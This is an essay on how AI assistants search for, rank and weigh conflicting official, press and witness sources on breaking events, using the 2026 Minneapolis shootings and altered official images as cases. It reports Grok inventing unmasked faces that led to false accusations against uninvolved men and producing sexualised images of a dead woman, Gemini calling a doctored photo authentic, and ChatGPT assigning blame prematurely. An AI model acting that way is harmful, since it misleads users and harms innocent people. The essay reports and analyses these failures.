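# How language models should weigh sources on a contested event after an official source has been discredited

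## How an assistant answers a question about an unfolding event

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about current events by searching the web and writing an answer from the pages they find. In the first hours after an event, those pages often contradict one another because the government, the press and the people who were there saw different things and have different reasons for speaking. The assistant has to weigh these accounts, which is harder when a public authority has already released doctored evidence or lied. An assistant that ignored everything the authority said afterwards would lose a lot of true information, but it would risk repeating the next falsehood if it trusted the authority as before.

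In an invented case, police officers shoot a man dead in a car park at noon, and at one o'clock someone asks an assistant, "Who fired first?" By then the police department has posted a statement that the man opened fire and officers shot back. A wire report (a story that a news agency such as Reuters or the Associated Press sells to other outlets) attributes that account to the department and adds that a shopkeeper saw no gun. A bystander has posted forty seconds of video captioned "he never fired". The soundtrack has two bursts of shots, but the camera points at the ground during the first.

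Few US adults turn first to a chatbot for breaking news. *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that in a December 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 36% went first to their preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 1% to a chatbot. But search engines now show AI-written summaries too, and 77% of US adults say they see them at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that, for some breaking stories, Google turns its summaries off for queries directly about the latest news and shows articles instead, but leaves them on for background questions about the same events.

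Chatbot use for news is growing from a low base. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 15% of US adults got news this way at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Of those who get news from chatbots, 57% say they at least sometimes run into information they think is inaccurate. Internationally, the Reuters Institute found that 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7%, and that 17% of the youngest age group did. A third of users ask a chatbot how reliable a news source is. That use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low.

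### Searching and ranking

The assistant first turns the question into search queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send more specific ones after reading the first results. The wording of these queries favours some sources over others. A query like "officers return fire suspect" uses the department's vocabulary, so it will tend to match the department's statement and the stories based on it. Adding "video" or "witness" makes the search more likely to find the bystander's account.

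The user's own wording can also favor one account. Someone who asks "Why did he shoot at the police?" has accepted the department's account before the search begins. In February 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories to six chatbots, then added a small false detail to some of the questions. Four models that had scored 88 to 96% on accurate questions scored between 19 and 70% on the altered ones. Noticing the false detail did not always lead to a correct answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of those questions correctly.

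All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79% against 89 to 91% for the other languages, and for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. One BBC Hindi story put Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a model that used an English-language trade site answered 10%. A chatbot could similarly overlook a local-language paper with a reporter in the car park and use an English-language source instead.

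The queries start retrieval, in which the assistant searches for documents and gives them to the model to answer from. A publisher's pages can be missing from those documents because its site blocks the assistant's crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically. Most news sites have a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers what they may collect, though obeying it is voluntary. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 71% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one of the bots that fetch pages for live answers. The BBC, the New York Times and AP News blocked every AI bot in the analysis, while Fox News, The Independent and Politico blocked none. The New York Post and the Daily Mail are among the blockers too, so the split does not follow politics. Blocking also varies by assistant. Search Engine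 Journal, covering the same analysis, noted that 49% of the sites blocked the crawler behind ChatGPT's search, but only 17% blocked the one that the AI search engine Perplexity uses to fetch pages at a user's request.

Most unreliable sites stay open to AI crawlers. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Popularity may explain some of the gap, as *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites figures of about 25% of the top thousand websites restricting AI crawlers and about 10% of the top million. The 60% also overstates how much reporting is missing from live answers, because it counts sites that block only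 crawlers gathering training data. Of the 70 large publishers covered in *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, by the consultancy FT Strategies, 39 fully block OpenAI's training crawler and 16 fully block its search crawler.

Licences can bring a publisher back into an assistant's answers. In October 2024 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* listed the Associated Press and Reuters among the company's partners, and explained that the product uses outside search engines and material supplied directly by partners. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, shows the effect in a small test with 100 news queries. The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and the BBC in none, though Perplexity used the BBC in 36% of its answers. OpenAI replied in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* that it respects the choice of publishers like BBC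 News that do not allow ChatGPT to use their content.

One assistant may receive the wire report on the shooting under licence, another may find it in a newspaper that reprinted it, and a third may not get it at all. The police statement is easier to get, because a department that wants people to read its account has little reason to block anyone. The bystander's video is often on a social platform where a text search finds the caption but not the footage. The model then receives only the caption, "he never fired", which is the weakest evidence the bystander provided.

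An assistant can still answer correctly without the original source. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC but answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, presumably from other outlets that carried the same facts. An hour after a shooting, though, those outlets may not have reported anything yet.

The search engine then ranks the remaining pages. A search can return hundreds of pages and the model reads only a handful, so it is unlikely to read one that ranks low. Search companies keep their formulas private, but they usually consider relevance, recency and the standing of the site. Standing favours the department and large newsrooms over an account opened last week. Recency has a less predictable effect, because it helps both a newly posted video and a new article that merely repeats the noon statement.

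### Reading, answering and citing

Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause and found that the model had misread the right page in only 3.3% of them. They attributed 38.8% to finding nothing adequate and 32.7% to finding a related page with different details. This is weak evidence on how well models judge between rival accounts, because each question had a single correct answer that the researchers took from one article. Two of the smaller categories deserve more attention in a live story. In 8.2% of the errors the model overrode the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, and in 1.5% it dropped or misapplied a qualifier, as when "proposed" becomes "enacted". A model describing the car park event could make the same kind of mistake by leaving out "police said".

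A model's training data contains nothing about a shooting that happened an hour ago, so its prior beliefs about how such stories generally turn out matter. Those beliefs can shift even with the language of the question. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (agreement only with the pro-Ukrainian statements) to 100, the answers averaged about −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian.

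If the model still has both the police statement and the caption at this point, it faces a source conflict, meaning that two retrieved documents give incompatible answers to the same question. It can adopt one account, report both and name the source of each, or answer that nobody has established who fired first. Its choice depends partly on its preferences for some kinds of source over others, which researchers have begun to measure.

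An assistant's wording shows the reader how much weight it gives each source. An assistant that writes "The man fired first" treats the department's account as fact. A better answer at one o'clock would be that police say the man fired first, that a bystander who filmed part of the shooting disputes it, and that the video does not show who fired first. An assistant that writes "police said" but "the bystander claimed" sides with the police, because "claimed" suggests doubt.

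Citations come last, and they are a poor guide to quality. The six chatbots attached at least one link to between 85 and 98% of their answers, but how often a model cited sources was not significantly related to how often it was right. *When Search Eats the Web* describes earlier work in which AI search engines credited fewer pages than they read, so a page can shape an answer without being cited. Many readers would not check the links anyway. Across 27 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original.

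### Official, press and participant sources

An official source is a government body, police force or other public authority speaking in its own name, in a press release, post, statistic or sworn statement. Its great advantage is access to evidence. The department's officers were in the car park, and it holds the body-camera recordings and the guns and can call on specialists who match bullets to barrels. Courts and legislatures can later hold the department to account, and lying under oath is a crime. The usual reason to distrust the department is that it is describing the conduct of its own staff, who may face charges. Its first statement also often comes from a press officer who was not there and relies on what the officers involved told a supervisor.

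A press source is a news organisation that reports under an editor and publishes corrections. Its reporters can call the hospital, ask the department to respond to the shopkeeper's account, and ask what the statement left out, and the outlet can be sued for libel if a story is false. But in the first hour a newsroom may have little more than the official statement and want to publish before its rivals. Outlets also choose stories and angles with an audience in mind.

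A participant source is a person who took part in or witnessed the event, including anyone who filmed it. The bystander saw the event directly, which the newsroom did not, and a recording is more reliable than a memory. But the bystander's view is partial, and here it misses the moment in question. Witnesses under stress misjudge distances and the order of events. Some witnesses are friends of the dead man, and an anonymous account may belong to someone who was never there and has reposted an old clip.

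People can move between these groups. The officer who fired is a participant when giving evidence about what happened, while the department's summary of that evidence is an official source.

Reliability is how strongly a source's claim indicates that the claim is true. It differs by kind of claim, and a single trust score for each source would hide these differences. The department is probably the best early source on where and when the shooting happened, but a weak one on whether its officers had to shoot. The audio in the bystander's video is good evidence that there were two bursts of gunfire, while the caption is one person's belief about who fired them.

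The number of sources can also mislead. By two o'clock, forty outlets may carry the line that the man fired first. If all forty took it from the department, they show only that the department said it, not that it is true. Corroboration requires evidence that doesn't depend on the department's account. One check is whether the second report would have been different if the first were false. A ballistics test would have been, but a reprinted wire story would not. Similarly, the bystander's caption is still one person's word after a million reposts. Retrieval makes this mistake easy because the model receives several pages from different outlets, in slightly different words, that may not be marked as copies. Counting origins instead of pages avoids the problem when articles say where they got a claim, but breaking stories don't always do so.

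### Error, dispute, falsehood and altered evidence

Suppose a laboratory finds the next day that the man's gun never fired. The department's statement was false, and an assistant has to work out what that implies about the department's other statements.

If the officers mistook a colleague's shot for the man's, the statement was an early error. Accounts from the first hour are often wrong, especially about casualty numbers and names. The assistant should drop the false claim and treat the department's other early details as provisional. A prompt correction counts in the department's favour.

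Disputes over interpretation need different treatment. Suppose the man had drawn the gun without firing, and the question is whether he "threatened" the officers. The department and the bystander could agree on everything the video shows and still disagree about that word, without either having misreported anything. An answer should describe what the footage shows and attribute the word "threatened" to whoever uses it.

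Showing that an official lied requires proof that the official knew the statement was false. Suppose records show that the department's spokesman had watched body-camera footage in which only officers fired, and then wrote that the man fired first. The assistant then has reason to doubt the same office's other claims wherever it has the same interest to protect, though much less reason to doubt its traffic figures.

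If the department also released the recording with the first burst cut from the soundtrack, it tampered with the material that reporters and courts use to check everyone's statements, including its own. An assistant should then require an original file or an independent copy before relying on the department's recordings, photographs or documents.

A source is discredited when evidence that others can check shows that it altered evidence or knowingly said something false. An accusation or an honest mistake does not discredit a source. Formulas for revising trust can make explicit the question of how far trust in a discredited source should fall, and for which claims.

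While an event is unfolding, an assistant can seldom tell whether a spokesman's false statement is an error or a lie, because it reads the same either way. Proof of what the spokesman knew may take months to emerge, through a court filing or a request for records. An assistant answering a question about the department's next shooting will find that proof only if it searches for the department's record as well as for the news.

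## The Minneapolis shootings of January 2026 and what chatbots said about them

In January 2026 federal agents shot and killed two US citizens in Minneapolis, Renee Good on the 7th and Alex Pretti on the 24th. Both died during Operation Metro Surge, an immigration crackdown by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Within hours of each shooting, federal officials, including a member of the cabinet, called the dead person a domestic terrorist. Bystanders' videos of both shootings contradicted parts of the official accounts. An assistant answering questions on either day faced the same conflict between sources as in the invented car park shooting.

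### Renee Good, 7 January

Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, had dropped her son off at school and was driving home when she encountered ICE agents on Portland Avenue. Her car was sideways in the street. One agent ordered her out and reached through her open window while another, Jonathan Ross, walked around the car. Good reversed briefly, then drove forward and to the right. Ross, who was at the front left of the car, fired three shots and killed her.

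Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that Good had refused orders to get out, used her vehicle as a weapon and tried to run over an officer, and called this "domestic terrorism". President Trump claimed that Good "ran over" the agent. The next day, *Experts question Kristi Noem calling Renee Good a ‘domestic terrorist’* (Sherman and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) summarised frame-by-frame analyses of the footage by the New York Times and the Washington Post. The newspapers found that the car moved toward an agent, but that he was able to get out of its way and fired at least two of the three shots from the side of the car as Good veered away.

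Trump's version was therefore wrong. Noem's was partly right, since Good did drive off when an agent told her to get out. Video is only indirect evidence of whether she "attempted" to hit Ross, because that depends on her intentions. Her turn to the right suggests she was trying to leave. The best evidence for the government is that the car first moved toward Ross. The first shot is the hardest to judge because he may have fired it from in front of the car.

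Under the FBI's definition, domestic terrorism is a dangerous act that breaks criminal law and appears intended to intimidate civilians or to influence the government by coercion. Even proof that Good had steered at Ross would not settle whether she had a political purpose. Federal law has no separate charge of domestic terrorism. Thomas Brzozowski, a former Justice Department counsel for domestic terrorism, told Sherman and Ramirez Uribe that the label was "a stretch", and objected more strongly to Noem using it before any investigation. DHS had already used the label in October 2025 for Marimar Martinez, whom a Border Patrol agent shot in Chicago. An assistant can report that Noem used the phrase and explain what it means, but it shouldn't use the phrase itself to describe Good.

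People still dispute whether the car struck Ross and whether he could reasonably have believed his life was in danger. DHS later said that he had suffered internal bleeding to the torso. FOX 9's *ICE officer who fatally shot Renee Good suffered internal bleeding* noted that the extent of the bleeding was unclear and that the department had not shared his condition. An injury caused by the car would show that it hit him, which would strengthen his claim of self-defence. But DHS has an interest in that conclusion, so an assistant should attribute the claim of injury to DHS until medical records or other independent evidence support it. Another car had dragged Ross about 50 yards in June 2025, which may help explain how he reacted but is not evidence of what Good intended.

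### Alex Pretti, 24 January

Pretti, also 37, was an intensive care nurse for the Department of Veterans Affairs. Wynnie Savageford, a witness, had been observing ICE in the area that morning. In her account, reported in MPR News' *Federal investigators interview key witness to Alex Pretti shooting, attorneys say* (2026), an agent pushed her to the ground after she asked to see a warrant. Pretti filmed her arrest and yelled at the agents to leave her alone. She was inside a federal vehicle when she saw agents kill him.

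DHS said it looked as if Pretti had "wanted to do maximum damage and massacre law enforcement", according to The Daily Beast's *Parents of Alex Pretti, Nurse Killed by CBP, Break Silence*. Noem described him as "brandishing" a weapon, and Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, called him a "would-be assassin". Joffe-Block, Huo and Nguyen (2026), in *DHS keeps making false claims about people*, compared these statements with the video, in which Pretti never drew his holstered handgun.

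A federal officer did take Pretti's gun. Raw Story's *Parents of slain Minneapolis ICU nurse call out Trump admin's 'sickening lies'* carries a still from a video obtained by Reuters, in which a crouching officer removes the gun from Pretti's waistband while another officer draws his own weapon. The caption places this before the fatal shots. Reuters checked the date and location using the original file's metadata, and matched the buildings, road layout and trees to satellite and file images. An assistant that can read captions but not watch footage could use a caption like this because it explains how Reuters checked the video.

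"Brandishing" is easier to check than "domestic terrorism" because a camera can record it. At her news conference, Noem stood in front of a photograph of Pretti's pistol. The photograph was good evidence that he carried a gun but no evidence that he had drawn it. A model could easily treat "officials released a photograph of the weapon" as support for the whole official account.

Pretti's parents said that he had a phone in his right hand and that his left hand was empty and raised. They live in Colorado and presumably learned this from the videos, so their statement should not count as a second eyewitness account. The statement also blamed ICE, although the two men who shot him worked for CBP. The parents were right that he was not holding a gun, which matters far more here, but a grieving family's statement needs checking too.

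On 29 January, Fox News host Sean Hannity asked Noem why "domestic terrorism" was appropriate. She did not defend the term and said officials were "continuing to gather information". Vice President JD Vance, who had shared Miller's "would-be assassin" claim, dismissed the idea of apologising, according to Common Dreams, a progressive outlet. In August the family's lawyer, Steve Schleicher, told FOX 9 that officials had still not retracted their statements, which he called lies (*ICE shootings*, 2026).

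The video shows that the brandishing claim was false, but not that Noem knew this when she made it. She may have been repeating what agents told their supervisors. On this evidence alone, DHS had made a serious false statement and not corrected it, but calling a source discredited requires proof that it knew the statement was false. An assistant would still have had good reason to stop treating DHS's first descriptions of people shot by its agents as fact, though little reason to doubt the department about the time or place of a shooting.

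The videos do not establish what each shooter saw or believed, including whether he knew that a colleague had taken the gun, and those questions matter to any criminal case.

Days after Pretti's death, a video surfaced of a clash between him and federal agents 11 days before he died. It shows him spitting at an SUV full of agents, then kicking it and breaking a tail light. Several agents then wrestle him to the ground. Trump wrote that Pretti was an "agitator and, perhaps, insurrectionist" whose "stock has gone way down".

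The earlier video undercuts any description of Pretti as someone who only watched and filmed, and it is evidence of his hostility to the agents. Because of it, investigators might also ask whether the men who shot him recognised him. But it has no bearing on whether he drew his gun on 24 January, which other footage shows directly. An assistant should include the clash in a profile of Pretti but leave it out of an answer about whether he brandished a weapon, unless the user asks about it.

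### Investigations and charges

State and federal authorities soon disagreed about who should investigate, so an assistant could not simply defer to "the official source". Michigan Public (2026) reported that the FBI had told Minnesota's investigators it would lead the inquiry into Good's shooting alone. Noem argued that the state had no jurisdiction, and Trump called its officials "crooked". After Pretti's death, federal authorities kept state investigators away from the scene. Minnesota went to court to preserve the evidence and set up a website to rebut federal claims. Experts quoted in AP's *Experts say the divide between Minnesota and federal authorities is unprecedented* (2026) said the split had no precedent. Minnesota's leading officials are Democrats with a political interest in the dispute, so their claims also needed checking against the footage.

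News pages about the investigations go out of date quickly. In January the FBI was leading the inquiry into Good's death. Mary Moriarty, the chief prosecutor for the county that includes Minneapolis, issued a demand for evidence with a deadline of 17 February. In it, she said the federal government had been clear that it was not investigating Good's death at all, according to the Hennepin County Attorney's Office. An assistant that retrieved only the January story would report the FBI inquiry but miss Moriarty's statement.

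The Justice Department announced a civil rights investigation into Pretti's death on 30 January. In February, the FBI formally refused to share its evidence with the state (CBS News, *FBI formally refuses to share evidence in Alex Pretti killing*). *Months after the ICE shootings in Minnesota, a federal probe remains elusive* (Anderson, 2026) reported in April that the status of the federal investigations was still unclear. Savageford's lawyers said the FBI interviewed her at the federal courthouse on 9 September. They took this as a sign that an investigation was under way, but the Justice Department did not immediately confirm it.

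Minnesota sued for the evidence in March. On 13 July, the county prosecutors announced that they and the state had obtained hard drives of federal evidence and Good's car (*Hennepin County Attorney's Office announces two-way evidence sharing*, 2026). Moriarty said the office had not prejudged either killing. PBS News' *Alex Pretti*, a page collecting coverage of the case, lists an Associated Press story of 23 October in which Minnesota officials say the Trump administration has stopped sharing evidence.

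Prosecutors had charged nobody in either killing when FOX 9 reviewed the cases on 20 August, and the Hennepin County Attorney's Office announced no such charges in its releases from 7 October to 16 November. Moriarty presented the last budget of her term in October, so a successor may have to decide whether to charge anyone. Good's family is suing the federal government and several immigration officials for wrongful death, as AP's *Renee Good's family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing* (2026) reported on 1 October.

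A search for "ICE agent charged Minneapolis shooting" may still find a case, because Minnesota has charged an agent over a third shooting. On 14 January, ICE agent Christian Castro shot Julio Sosa-Celis, a Venezuelan man, in the thigh. Federal prosecutors charged Sosa-Celis and another man with assault, alleging that they had beaten an officer with a broom handle and a snow shovel. GBH (2026) reported that the prosecutors then asked a judge to dismiss the assault charges because new video contradicted the allegations.

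In May the state charged Castro with four counts of assault and one of falsely reporting a crime, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison praises charges against ICE agent* (2026). In August he was in a Texas jail, and Governor Greg Abbott was refusing to send him to Minnesota. Law360's *ICE Agent Reportedly Indicted Over Lies About Minn. Shooting* later described reports from anonymous sources that a federal grand jury had indicted an ICE agent for lying to investigators about shooting a man in Minneapolis.

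If Minnesota proves that Castro made a false report, that would give an assistant another reason to treat a DHS statement based on an agent's report as the agent's own account, and to look for video before relying on it. It would not by itself show that officials who repeated Castro's account knew it was false.

### ChatGPT's answer about Good

The day after Good's death, the conservative commentator Katie Miller, a former Trump aide married to Stephen Miller, warned on X that "ChatGPT is dangerously woke". She was responding to another user's screenshots of an answer from ChatGPT. *MAGA Goon Rages at ‘Woke’ ChatGPT Take on Mom’s Slaying*, a Daily Beast article openly hostile to Miller, quotes the answer. Citing "available video and reporting", ChatGPT wrote that the agents "escalated" the stop, gave Good "conflicting commands", and shot at her while she was trying to drive off. It placed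 responsibility for the shooting on the agent "who pulled the trigger".

The statement that Ross fired as Good tried to leave was well supported. Bystander videos were already public, and according to the newspapers' analyses, he fired at least two shots as she veered away. But in the passages quoted, ChatGPT left out the most important fact on the other side, that the car had first moved toward an agent. Without that fact, a reader would have a poor idea of why anyone defended the shooting.

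ChatGPT's claim of "conflicting commands" needed more support. Footage shows an officer screaming at Good to get out of the car, but the commands conflicted only if someone also told her to do something incompatible, such as drive away. In the quoted answer, ChatGPT does not identify a second command or say who heard it. If that detail came from a witness, ChatGPT should have attributed it.

"Escalated" mixes description with blame. It could mean only that the encounter became more dangerous when the agent reached into the car, which is a fair reading of the video, but most readers would probably also take it to mean the agents behaved badly. "An agent ordered her out and reached through her window" would have stated the facts and let readers judge the conduct.

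The sentence about responsibility is ambiguous. It was correct as a statement about who killed Good, since nobody disputes that an ICE agent fired the shots. But in an answer about a disputed killing, readers will usually take "responsibility" to mean moral or legal blame. Blame depends on whether Ross could reasonably have believed he was in mortal danger, which the evidence available on 8 January did not settle. Prosecutors with far more evidence had announced no decision ten months later.

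Miller claimed that ChatGPT had misdescribed the sequence of events, and called an AI that "wrongly judges an outcome" a threat to the world. His first complaint is mostly wrong, because the video supported the central point that Ross fired as Good was leaving. His second complaint is stronger, because ChatGPT had apparently assigned responsibility before any investigation could establish whether the shooting was justified. Its verdict was premature, though not necessarily wrong, and Noem had judged Good just as early.

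A better answer that day would have reported Noem's claim that Good tried to run over an officer. It would then have explained that in the videos the car moves toward an agent before turning away, and that the agent fired at least two of his three shots from the side. It could also have said that nobody had yet established whether the shooting was legally justified. A supporter of the administration would still have learned from this answer that Trump's "ran over" claim was false, so it would not have been a compromise between the two sides.

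One set of screenshots is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handled the shooting in general. The quoted exchange does not include the user's prompt, and "Who is to blame?" is more likely to draw a verdict than "What happened?" The same model can also answer differently when someone repeats a question or when the search returns other pages. The multiple-choice test by Suzgun and colleagues the following month could not measure how a model assigns blame. Testing assistants on the Good shooting would require asking several of them the same neutral question many times and saving the pages each one retrieved.

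### Invented faces and other false pictures

Critics of ICE spread false evidence as well. Ross had covered the lower part of his face, and in the hours after the shooting users on X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to remove the mask. Grok produced realistic pictures of a bare-faced man, and people shared them with a name attached, as if they showed the agent. Two men with that name, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune and a gun shop owner in Missouri, were accused online, though neither had anything to do with the shooting. The newspaper had to deny publicly that its publisher was the agent.

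An image generator cannot recover a face from behind a mask, because the original picture doesn't show the mouth or jaw. It fills the gap with plausible features and would probably produce a different face on another attempt. The result may look sharper than the real footage and therefore be more persuasive, but it is no better as evidence. Running the generated picture through facial recognition doesn't help, since the software would be searching for a face that Grok partly made up.

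These images could influence an assistant's answer even if it never saw them. A text search could find hundreds of posts repeating the false name, but like reprints of one police statement, they would all have a single origin, the invented face. Checking the name required evidence that did not come from the picture, such as court records or a reporter's confirmation.

Grok also reportedly produced sexualised images of Good after her death. The Daily Beast, citing the Guardian, reported that users had asked it to show her with a bullet wound in her forehead. Hours after these reports, Miller recommended xAI as the only "truth-seeking" AI. The images are evidence of weak safeguards on Grok's image tool, but they don't show how Grok would have answered a written question about the shooting, so they can't settle Miller's comparison with ChatGPT.

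Some of the evidence about Pretti was fabricated too. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, displayed on the Senate floor an AI-enhanced image of the moments before Pretti's death, in which one of the agents had no head. Durbin's office expressed regret and said staff had not realised the picture had been altered. The image added nothing to the case against DHS, because genuine videos already contradicted the brandishing claim, and it gave the department's defenders a reason to question real footage.

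That month the White House also published an altered picture of a woman under arrest in Minnesota. An assistant should ask for the original file in each case, whoever the picture helps. The original footage of Good's death showed a masked man, and until reporters identified him as Ross, an assistant asked who he was should have said that his name was not publicly known.

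## Three cases of officials altering evidence

The videos from Minneapolis proved some federal statements false but could not show whether the officials knew they were false. An edited photograph or rewritten report is stronger evidence of knowledge, because whoever makes the change has usually seen the original. Since 2020, three official sources have given the public a picture or figure that someone had altered or reduced. They are Donald Trump's Republican White House, the Democratic administration of New York governor Andrew Cuomo, and Kensington Palace, the nonpartisan office of the Prince and Princess of Wales.

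### The White House photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 18 January 2026 demonstrators entered Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, during a Sunday service and chanted against a pastor who was also a senior ICE official. Four days later federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over the protest. At 10:21 that morning Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph on X of an officer leading her away, her face calm. At 10:54 the White House posted the same scene, but with Levy Armstrong sobbing. Text across the picture called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots".

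In *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Thompson (2026) laid one picture over the other and found that the background, the officer's body and the pixelated blur over the officer's face matched exactly. Two photographs taken even a second apart would differ in more than one woman's expression, so someone must have edited one picture to make the other. The identical blur suggests that the editor started from Noem's version or from the file her staff used. Blavity noted that the edit also darkened Levy Armstrong's skin, and reported that the New York Times and the Guardian had both found the picture to be digitally altered. The image searches in The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) found no copy of the crying version older than the White House's post.

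The blur in Noem's picture is an edit too. But anyone can see it, and it hides a face without inventing one.

The Intercept also tried to find out which software had made the change. Google's SynthID system puts an invisible watermark in pictures that Google's AI tools create or edit, and people can check for it by uploading a picture to the company's chatbot, Gemini. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes three attempts, each with a different result. Gemini first answered that SynthID had found markers in the White House picture and in a cropped copy, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original. Hours later it called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". Within another hour, it answered that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI, but that another company's tools might have made the picture.

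The second answer may not have come from the detector. The answer did not mention SynthID, and it described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's picture but not the one in question. The other two answers contradict each other. Either the detector found a watermark that was not there or it later missed a real one, and outsiders have no easy way to tell which. Google's staff could not reproduce the first result, and The Intercept had not saved the exact wording of its prompt. The Intercept updated its original story and headline two days later.

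The comparison with Noem's picture proves the alteration without a detector. The dispute over SynthID concerns only which tool someone used. An assistant should therefore write that the White House posted a digitally altered photograph, and leave out the claim that Google's AI made it. If the assistant had relied only on Gemini's second answer, it would have told the user that a doctored picture was real.

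SynthID worked better when the fact-checking site Snopes used it to expose a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, as described in The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. But the system recognises only pictures from participating companies, which OpenAI joined in May 2026, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*. A watermark is therefore fairly good evidence that AI was involved, but its absence is little evidence that a picture is genuine.

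When reporters asked about the edit, the White House referred them to a post by its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, who wrote that "the memes will continue". An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026), treated this as a tacit admission. The meme defence has some merit, because Trump and the White House had already shared AI pictures of the president dressed as the pope and conducting an orchestra, which few people would mistake for news photographs. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame told AFP that one could think of such images as modern newspaper cartoons, though he saw "a notable lack of decorum" in official accounts posting them.

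A cartoon works as a joke only if viewers can tell it is a joke. This picture looked real, carried no label and was used to announce an arrest that had actually happened. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work. He said that people who spend their lives online would recognise a meme, but that "your grandparents" might not, because it looks real. An assistant that retrieves the picture without the argument that followed is in a similar position to the grandparents.

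Dorr's reply also makes an innocent mistake unlikely. Senator Durbin's office later said that its staff had not realised their picture of the Pretti shooting was altered. The White House could have given a similar explanation and posted the real photograph. Instead it promised more such pictures, which is unusually direct evidence about how far to trust the next one.

Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest, and she released the recording the next day. Brook and Raza (2026) reported in the AP article *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* that she did not appear to cry at any point in the video, which lasts more than seven minutes and ends with agents leading her into a vehicle. One agent, holding up a phone, told her that the footage would not go on Twitter and that "we don't want to create a false narrative". The published photograph may have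 come from another camera, so the exchange does not prove that the agent broke a promise. Levy Armstrong said the video exposed the administration's use of AI. It shows how she behaved, which matters more, but not whether the administration used AI.

The White House is discredited as a source of photographs because anyone can check the alteration and its reply shows that it knew. The evidence does not show who edited the picture, but an office that publishes an altered picture and then defends it is responsible for the alteration.

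Both Noem's photograph and the family's video show the arrest, so it is not in doubt. Noem's post also named a charge, conspiracy against rights under section 241 of the federal criminal code, and the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Levy-Armstrong et al* lists that charge along with one of interfering with worship. Neither charge is for rioting, so an assistant should attribute the description "church riots" to the officials who used it, whatever it thinks of the photograph.

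Whether the protesters committed a federal crime is still undecided. Prosecutors allege that about 40 people took over the church and that worshippers fled in fear. An analysis in Lawfare accepted that the protest was disruptive and might have broken state or local trespass law, but called the federal charges "overreach at best". By November all 38 defendants had pleaded not guilty, and a court was hearing more than 60 motions, many to dismiss charges, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). The altered picture is poor evidence on the question. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that he would try to use it to show that the prosecution was political, while the civil rights lawyer Ron Kuby expected it to lead to no dismissal or serious sanction.

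The photograph from Noem's department was accurate and exposed the White House's forgery, although the same department made the false brandishing claim about Alex Pretti two days later. An assistant that treated both offices as one discredited source, "the Trump administration", would have discarded the best evidence against the White House's picture.

### New York's count of nursing-home deaths

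For much of 2020, New York's published count of COVID-19 deaths in nursing homes left out residents who caught the virus in a home and died in hospital. Each death in the count was real, but the count was far too low as a total for residents. An audit described in The Well News' *Audit Confirms New York Nursing Home Deaths Were Hidden From the Public* found that between April 2020 and February 2021 the health department often switched between counting deaths in the homes and counting residents' deaths anywhere, and gave the public "virtually no explanation" for the changes.

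Cuomo helped start the investigation that exposed the gap. After nursing homes complained in April 2020 about shortages of protective equipment, he asked the health department and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, to investigate the homes (Petrie-Flom Center, 2021). The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New York AG finds COVID-19 nursing home deaths vastly underreported* (2021) reports that James's office requested information directly from 62 homes, about a tenth of the state's total. Those homes reported 685 more deaths to her office than appeared in the department's figures, a gap of about 55%, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise (2021).

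This was real corroboration, because the homes' figures did not pass through the department's press office. However, figures from only a tenth of the homes could not establish an exact statewide total. The homes had interests of their own, since they were under investigation for how they had treated residents, but inventing extra deaths would hardly have helped them.

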